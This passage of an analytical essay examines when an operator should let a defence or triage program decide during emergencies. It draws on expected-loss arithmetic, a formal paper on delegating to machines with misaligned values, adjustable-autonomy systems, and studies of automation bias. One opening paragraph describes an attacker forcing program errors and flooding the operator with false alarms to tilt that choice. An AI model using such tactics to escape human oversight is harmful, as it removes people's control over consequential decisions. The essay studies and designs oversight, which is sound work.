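An attacker can change both the loss from letting the program decide and the loss from waiting for the operator. Suppose he learns to bring about cases in which the program departs from her choice 40% of the time, perhaps by striking on days unlike any in its records. The loss from letting it decide is then 0.20, so she should wait. If he can also send her so many false alarms that she needs two minutes, the loss from waiting rises to 0.24 and the program is the better choice again. She therefore needs to know the match rate in the cases an attacker could choose, not just the rate measured on past attacks.

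The size of a program's departures from its operator's choices matters as much as their number. A hospital's program might match its operator 99% of the time but take patient records offline in the other 1%, at a loss of 20 each time. The expected loss is 0.20, so with the same 90-second delay the operator should wait, even though a program that matched only 85% of choices was good enough for the payroll.

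The comparison also assumes that the operator always makes the choice she would endorse on reflection. If she chooses differently 10% of the time under pressure, with the same loss of 0.5 each time, the total loss from waiting for her is 0.23. The program would then be better even in the attacker's cases.

### Delegating to a machine with different values

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of when such a handover is rational. In this account, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the machine's beliefs are, how closely its values match the operator's, and what actions are open to it (its "reach"). The paper was published in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

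Their main theorem shows that an operator can rationally be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she would agree with the machine's ranking of actions after learning what it believes and values. If she would then prefer one action to another, the machine must prefer it too. The machine may know more than she does, because she makes the comparison after learning its beliefs.

The proof shows that a single disagreement is enough to rule out handing over everything:

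1. Suppose that, knowing the machine's beliefs and values, the operator would evacuate an innocent stranger, while the machine would evacuate a soldier.
2. Construct a choice between two orders. If the machine has those beliefs and values, one order evacuates the stranger and the other evacuates the soldier. If it has any others, both orders lead to the same result.
3. The machine is certain of its own beliefs and values, so it compares the orders only where they differ, and picks the one that evacuates the soldier.
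4. The operator expects to lose by this and to gain nothing in the other cases. She should therefore keep this decision, which means she can't rationally hand over every decision.

If there is no such disagreement, the machine always picks an action that she would find best if she had its information, so she never loses by delegating. The proof assumes that any two actions can be combined into orders like these. A triage machine will never face most such choices, so the theorem doesn't rule out delegating a narrow task.

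In the paper's example of a narrow task, the operator will be able to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is as likely as not. The machine will forecast the chance of rain as either 60% or 40%. She believes its forecasts are much too cautious, and that rain is certain if the forecast is 60% and impossible if it is 40%.

| Price of the bet | What the machine does | Her expected gain if it decides | Her expected gain if she decides |
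|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Always buys | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | Buys if it says 60% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Never buys | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 0.90, she and the machine still disagree, because she would want to buy if it reported 60% to her, but it would refuse. She can't lose by delegating, though, because without the machine she would refuse too.

The machine in that example shares her values and differs only in its beliefs. Another example in the paper is closer to the problem of an imperfect profile. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Its average value is −$12.50, so an operator who knows nothing more will leave it closed. An adviser learns one amount the box does not hold and decides for her. But he weighs amounts by their square roots, so he treats a $400 loss as only four times as bad as a $25 loss, when to her it is 16 times as bad.

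Based on the paper's list of outcomes, the adviser's choices earn her about $22.92 on average, compared with nothing if she decides for herself. An adviser with the same information and her values would earn her $29.17. The information is therefore worth much more to her than the $6.25 she loses because their values differ. The 2025 version adds a $50 fee and still concludes that she should delegate. This appears to be a mistake, since the fee would turn her gain into a loss of about $27. The example supports delegation only if the fee is below $22.92.

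The options available to a machine can matter as much as its values. In a third example, the operator can choose from three boxes worth an average of 0.67 to her, while a machine with the same beliefs and values can choose from those and two more, which raises the average to 1.90. Extra options can also lead to harm, as with the hospital program that could take patient records offline. A rule against that action might make the program safe enough to use, even if it matched its operator no better than before.

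For decisions that aren't known in advance, Herrmann and colleagues compare the operator's expected loss from mistakes with the machine's. If both face the same decisions, she should delegate when the machine's expected loss is no higher than hers. The formula leaves out delay, but adding the loss from waiting to her side gives the comparison in the payroll example. The researchers also assume that operator and machine both maximise expected utility. They acknowledge that real AI systems may not, and present their results as a benchmark.

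### Choosing who decides during the emergency

The program can ask the operator, wait for a set time and then act if she hasn't answered, so she doesn't have to choose in advance between always waiting and always handing over the decision. Suppose she answers the payroll alert in 20 seconds half the time and in 160 seconds the other half, which still averages 90 seconds.

| Plan | Expected cost in ordinary cases | Expected cost in the attacker's cases |
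|---|---|---|
| Let the program decide at once | 0.075 | 0.200 |
| Wait for the operator, however long she takes | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Ask her, wait 20 seconds, then let the program decide | 0.078 | 0.140 |

In the attacker's cases, the timed plan is clearly the best. If she hasn't answered after 20 seconds, she will need another 140 seconds, and waiting for her would lose 0.28, so the program should act. In ordinary cases, not asking at all is slightly better.

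Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. A system with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself as the situation changes. Earlier systems typically chose once whether to ask a person and wait or to act alone. A system that asked was stuck if the person didn't answer, and one that acted alone only to avoid a delay could make a poor decision.

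A strategy can also include steps that give the operator more time to answer. For example, the payroll program could halve the speed of all downloads while it waits for the operator. The loss from a ninety-second wait would then be 0.09 instead of 0.18, plus any loss the slowdown causes the staff.

Scerri and colleagues used the method in software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for their own research group. The assistants ran for more than six months and made thousands of decisions about when to ask. Some users wanted to make certain decisions themselves, so the researchers let them set fixed limits on what the assistants could do. This is good evidence that the method works in practice, but the tasks were ones where a mistake does little harm.

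*RIAACT*, a 2008 paper by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, applies the idea to fires that spread within seconds. In its model, a human commander makes better decisions about where to send fire engines but takes about three seconds, while the software takes about half a second. If the commander is in charge and more than 3.6 seconds remain, the commander should decide. With less time, the software should take over. Settling a disagreement between the two also takes time, so it is worth trying only if enough remains. In simulations, this policy saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the commander's decision, though the advantage shrank when disagreements took longer to settle. The commander was simulated too, so the results don't show how a real one would behave.

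The best time to hand over the decision also depends on who is on duty. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a system that learns when its operators would step in. It can leave an action to a person, ask for approval, act while a person watches, or act alone. It uses approvals, refusals and overrides to estimate how each operator will respond in each situation, taking into account whether the operator is busy or tired.

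In one example, a robot can reach a valuable destination only by crossing ice, which an expert operator can manage but an apprentice can't. An older model that treats all operators alike assigns the ice a success rate of about 50% and always sends the robot to a less valuable destination. The new model sends the robot across the ice when an expert is available and asks for help only on the difficult stretch. However, it assumes that the operators' condition can be observed, which may be hard if the link is poor.

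### A Dutch experiment on shared triage

These methods decide when a machine should take over, but people may not feel in control when it does. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) studied this with seven health professionals in the Netherlands. In each round of a simulated pandemic, participants decided whether each of 16 patients should go to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. After a round alone, participants worked with a software agent in three ways.

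| The agent's role | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| It recommended care and the person decided | They felt in control, but many changed their decision when the agent disagreed |
| It left morally difficult patients to the person and handled the rest, and the person could reassign them | They felt some control, but most struggled to keep track of all the patients |
| It decided every case by the person's stated priorities, with no override | They were uncomfortable, and none felt in control |

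The last arrangement is closest to the proposal to measure priorities in advance. Some participants recognised that the agent was following their answers, but this did not make them feel in control, and they felt less responsible for what happened to the patients. Six of the seven liked this arrangement least, and the seventh would accept it only with the power to overrule the agent. This is a problem for the proposal because, as van der Waa and colleagues point out, people who don't feel responsible are less motivated to supervise.

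A better profile might have helped, because the one in the experiment was very crude. Participants said only whether they would favour patients by age, profession, sex and family situation. The agent scored the severity of each patient's symptoms from 1 to 3, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each preference, depending on whether the patient fitted it. Patients with 2.5 or more went to intensive care if a bed was free. A severely ill patient who fitted none of a participant's four preferences would score 2 and go to the ward, while a moderately ill patient who fitted all four would score 3 and go to intensive care. Few medics would accept that result, even if they had given those answers.

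The experiment measured whether people felt in control, not whether they were. It had few participants, and they all tried the arrangements in the same order, so it can't show how common these reactions are. But some participants clearly trusted the agent too much. One accepted its advice because "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the choices of ten people who weren't medical experts. The agent could explain its decisions, but participants rarely read the explanations while working. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said.

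Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) used a pandemic triage task in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* to ask whether keeping a person involved is enough to prevent biased decisions. It was not enough in *Just Following AI Orders*, where clinicians and laypeople chose between sending medical help and sending the police to mental health crises. They showed no bias without advice, but when a biased program recommended what to do, they sent the police more often to emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men.

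### When a veto is too short to use

Giving the operator time to veto a choice is worthwhile only if she catches enough of the choices she would reject to make up for the harm done by waiting. In the payroll example, a 20-second window adds 0.04 of harm. The program's ordinary mismatches do 0.075 of harm, so she would have to catch more than 53% of them. In the attacker's cases, mismatches do 0.20 of harm, so she would have to catch just over 20%. If she also blocks some choices that she would have approved with more time, she needs to catch a larger share of the mismatches.

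Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, makes these levels harder to reach. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured it in a simulated drone war. The 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which they didn't know was random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

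When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time and their decision about firing 62% of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54%. In a second experiment with different virtual robots, people again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

Participants had no deadline, so haste doesn't explain the result. But they had nothing to check, because the symbol had disappeared. An operator whose veto expires before she can examine the evidence is in much the same position. If she stood by her own view in only 42% of disagreements, as these participants did, the benefits of the 20-second window would not outweigh its drawbacks in ordinary cases, though it would still help against the attacker. She might do even worse, because the participants gave their own answer before they heard the robot's, whereas an operator with a veto may see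 the machine's choice first.

Experts are less easily swayed by poor advice, but it can still mislead them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI made them more accurate on average, but in about 7% of judgements, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, counted 38 correct answers abandoned because of wrong advice and 29 errors corrected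 with the AI's help.

Half the images had a time limit. The limit did not make the reversals more common, but under it the experts relied more on the AI and their resulting errors were larger. Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on automation when they were short of time. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found no automation bias in two studies of decisions that weren't urgent. The bias is therefore not universal, and a developer has to measure it for the specific operators and task.

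In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before and after seeing an AI's figures. According to LISAvienna, a life-science organisation in Vienna, the AI shifted their estimates of the risk of death by about 30% on average. If the AI's figures were better than theirs, the shift would have helped. But an operator is given a veto to catch the machine's mistakes, and will miss them if they move towards its answer every time.

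Checking also helps less when time is short. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions, then searched the medical literature and answered again. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high pressure. A veto window should therefore be long enough for the operator to do the check that could change her mind.

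How the machine presents a case can also help. In the study of mental health crises, a biased program did not sway people when it flagged features of the case without recommending a response. A defence program could likewise report that the payroll database is sending out an unusual amount of data, and let the operator form a view before it shows its plan. This takes some of the available time, so it suits emergencies that last minutes better than those that last seconds.

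A short window for overrides can also distort what a system learns from them. If an operator lets ten choices pass because she has no time to check them, the system may record ten cases of agreement and prompt her less often in future.
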